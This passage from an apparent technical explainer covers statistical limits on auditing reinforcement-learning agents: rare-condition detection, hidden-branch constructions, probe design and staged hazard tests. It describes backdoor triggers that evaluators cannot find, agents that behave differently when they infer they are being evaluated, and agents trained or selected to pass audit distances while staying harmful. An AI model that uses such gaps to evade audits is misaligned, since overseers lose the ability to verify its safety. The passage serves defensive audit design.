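If a condition occurs in 1 in 1,000 logged episodes, the auditor needs 2,996 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. Until it occurs, a safe agent and an agent that is dangerous only in that condition can produce identical logs, so no calculation can tell them apart. Srivastava uses this to put a limit on any estimate of average harm. Let r be the share of test episodes with the condition, f its share of future episodes, and L the extra harm the dangerous agent does in it. After n independent test episodes, any method has an expected error, for at least one of the two agents,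 of at least

$$\frac{fL}{4}\,(1-r)^n.$$

With 1,000 episodes, r = 1/10,000, f = 1/2 and L = 1, the limit is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This result is about tests before release. The problem is smaller for audits of deployment logs, because the logs come from the conditions in which people actually use the agent. It returns when the operator opens a new site, winter comes, or the agent gets a new group of users. An audit report should therefore list the conditions the logs cover, so the operator knows when to ask for another audit.

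An attacker may also have built in a condition that switches on unsafe behaviour, such as a code phrase. Srivastava argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could produce such triggers at will, while an evaluator without the key would have practically no chance of finding one by querying the agent.

### One odd branch among thousands

Being able to question the agent directly doesn't always make the search short. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct an environment in which an auditor has to look almost everywhere:

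1. Every episode starts in the same place, and chance sends the agent down one of M branches, all equally likely.
2. The agent moves along its branch to a common end state. At each step it picks action 0 or 1, but its choice affects neither its route nor its reward.
3. There are M possible policies. Policy i picks action 1 all along branch i and action 0 everywhere else.
4. The auditor knows all this, but not which policy the operator has deployed. In each query, the auditor names a state and receives the policy's action probabilities there.

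In a warehouse, the branches could be aisles, and action 1 could be driving with the warning horn switched off. All M policies visit the same states equally often, so the distance between their state distributions is zero. Their state-action occupancies differ, but with 10,000 branches the total variation distance between any two is only about 0.00013, which sampling noise would easily hide.

A query on a branch reveals only whether that branch is the odd one. After queries on n different branches, the auditor has found the odd branch with probability n/M. Otherwise the auditor has to guess among the M − n branches that remain, which adds

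$$\frac{M-n}{M}\times\frac{1}{M-n}=\frac1M.$$

With n queries and M branches, the chance of success is at most (n + 1)/M. To identify the policy with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error, the auditor needs at least (1 − δ)M − 1 queries. For 10,000 branches and δ = 0.1, that is at least 8,999 queries.

An auditor who can only wait for the odd branch to appear in logs that record actions needs about 23,000 episodes for the same 90 per cent chance. Asking direct questions therefore reduces the work by a factor of only about 2.5.

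The paper's title says "exponentially" because Shihab and colleagues measure the variety of near-optimal policies in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of queries. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of branches. Ten thousand policies amount to about 13.3 bits.

Having many good policies doesn't by itself make auditing hard. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths between opposite corners, all equally good, but an auditor can identify a robot's path with 14 queries. The auditor asks what the robot does in the first cell, then in the next cell on its path, and so on. Each answer rules out many paths, whereas an answer about a hidden branch usually rules out only one policy.

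In general, the auditor needs at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/b queries, where b is the largest number of policies that give an unusual answer in any one state. If b is 100 in the example with 10,000 policies, this minimum falls from 8,999 to 90. Shihab and colleagues present the hidden branches as a deliberate construction, not as a typical environment. Their calculation treats every branch as equally suspicious, but a real auditor can start with the aisles where people work.

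### When each answer is noisy

A real agent usually returns one action per query, not its action probabilities. If it normally sounds the horn half the time and does so slightly less often in the odd aisle, an auditor can learn almost nothing about this difference from a single answer.

Let β be the KL divergence between the normal and the unusual action distributions, which measures the information in one sample from the right place. With n samples spread over M candidate places, an average of n/M come from the right place, so the auditor has about nβ/M of information in total. A reliable test therefore needs on the order of M/β samples. Shihab and colleagues prove that this limit holds even if the auditor chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

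They also calculated sample sizes from measurements of two trained agents. One steers a simulated robot through a maze, and the other plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The last column gives the sample size for scanning every candidate place, including the extra samples needed to limit false alarms.

| Change in behaviour | Candidate places | Information per sample, in nats | M/β | Samples for a cautious scan |
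|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small shift in action | 160 | 0.02 | 8,000 | 203,007 |
| Maze, larger shift | 160 | 0.5 | 320 | 8,121 |
| Breakout, different main action | 10,000 | 3.61 | 2,773 | 127,688 |

The Breakout row shows why M/β is only a lower limit on the number of samples needed. With 2,773 samples, the auditor could look at no more than 28 per cent of the 10,000 screens, so the test would usually miss the one odd screen.

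### Choosing new test runs

Instead of waiting for rare situations, an auditor with enough access can create them. Li and colleagues add a small number of new runs, called probes, to a fixed set of logs. They direct the probes towards states and actions that the policy under audit often visits but the logs rarely contain. Their criterion is

$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}=1+\chi^2(d\,\|\,q),$$

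where d is the state-action occupancy of the policy under audit, and q is that of the logs and probes combined. Ψ is 1 for a perfect match and infinite if the combined data leave out anything the policy does. Under conditions on the accuracy of the estimated occupancies, the mean squared error of the audit's estimate is at most a constant times Ψ divided by the number of runs.

Suppose, leaving actions aside, that the policy under audit spends 10 per cent of its time in a walkway, but the walkway accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the logs. Ψ is then 10.8. Adding new runs of the same policy until they make up a tenth of all runs lowers Ψ to 1.7. If those new runs instead spend half their time in the walkway, Ψ falls to 1.05. The best probes therefore visit states that are rare in the logs more often than the policy normally does.

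The probes still have to get to the walkway somehow, so the method considers only occupancies that some policy can produce. It works in rounds:

1. Estimate from all the data so far how the environment responds to each action.
2. Calculate where the policy under audit would go.
3. Find the achievable probe occupancy with the lowest Ψ, and the policy that produces it.
4. Run that policy a few times and add the results to the data.

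After the last round, the method reweights the observed rewards to estimate the audited policy's average return (total discounted reward). Li and colleagues tested it in a small gridworld, in LunarLander (a simulated landing craft), and in a driving simulator built on Waymo's recordings of real traffic.

| Test and error measure | Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Random probes | Runs of the audited policy | Designed probes |
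|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, mean squared error | 100 | 5 | 8.812 | 8.494 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
| Gridworld, mean squared error | 200 | 100 | 8.018 | 1.814 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| LunarLander, mean squared error | 2,000 | 200 | 123.59 | 126.95 | 57.62 | 6.43 |
| Waymo, root mean squared error × 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| Waymo, root mean squared error × 100 | 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

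Designed probes matched or beat the other kinds of probe in all but two of the 40 settings, and the table includes both exceptions. In the Waymo exception, the difference of 0.17 is about as large as the standard errors of the two figures (0.12 and 0.18), so it could easily be due to chance.

These gains require much more access than an auditor with only logs has. The auditor must know the policy's action probabilities and the rewards, and must be able to run new policies in the same environment. The probes show what happens when the agent takes known actions in unfamiliar places. They don't uncover a branch on which the agent secretly behaves differently, so the auditor must supply that information at the start.

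The estimate is also an average. The penalty for a crash in LunarLander is 100 points, so an extra crash in 1 of 10,000 runs lowers the average return by at most about 0.01 points. This is far smaller than the typical error of even the best estimate in the LunarLander tests, which was about 2.5 points (a mean squared error of 6.43). Li and colleagues leave designing probes for the worst outcomes to future work.

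An auditor who can run the agent but can't see its action probabilities can still stage known hazards. Suppose a person steps in front of a robot in 1 of 1,000 deliveries. After 300 staged encounters without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance of a collision per encounter, and so 1 in 100,000 per delivery from this hazard. Supporting the same bound from ordinary logs would take about 300,000 deliveries without such a collision. This works only if staged encounters resemble real ones and the auditor knows how often real ones happen.

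Staged tests also rely on the agent behaving the same way in the test as it does at work. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model can infer that it is being evaluated, its behaviour in the evaluation can't rule out that it would behave differently elsewhere. Staged tests should therefore look as much like ordinary work as possible, and the auditor should compare them with any similar encounters in the logs.

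### When the agent is trained on the audit distance

A small distance from the reference is evidence of safety only if unsafe agents are less likely to have one. Suppose 20 per cent of agents are unsafe, and 90 per cent of safe agents but only 10 per cent of unsafe ones pass the audit. The chance that an agent that passed is unsafe is then

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.9}\approx 2.7\ \text{per cent}.$$

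Suppose developers train their agents to reduce the audit distance, and 99 per cent of both safe and unsafe agents pass. If the training hasn't made any unsafe agent safe, an agent that passes has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the same as before the audit.

Selection can have the same effect without any training on the distance. If a developer builds 50 unsafe versions, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A team that keeps revising its agent until it passes is also selecting on the audit distance, even if nobody intends to cheat.

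Penalising an agent during training for its distance from a trusted policy can still make it safer. Shihab and colleagues consider a penalty of λ times the total variation between the agent's state-action occupancy and that of a trusted policy that already earns the highest possible reward. Any policy whose penalised score is within α of the best possible is then at most α/λ from the trusted one. On a 6-by-6 grid with 252 equally good paths and α = 0.01, setting λ to 0.02 leaves 16 paths within α of the best score, and setting it to 0.10 leaves only the trusted path.

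The earlier limits on extra harm still apply to an agent trained this way, provided the measured distance is accurate and harm depends only on what the log records. But a low distance no longer suggests that the agent is also safe in ways the audit doesn't measure. Training reduces the measured distance by whatever change is easiest, which may alter the recorded states without removing the harm. The search methods in Zhu and Chang's hotel simulator failed in much this way.

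Keeping some approved demonstrations secret helps if the agent has only learned to copy the ones it trained on, but not if both sets leave out the same variable, such as speed near people. The auditor therefore also needs checks that the developer hasn't used for training or selection, such as explicit rules, staged hazards and a random sample of episodes for people to read. The developer should disclose whether training used the audit distance or anything close to it, and how many versions it tested before submitting one. The new checks also lose their value if the developer later uses their results to choose between versions.
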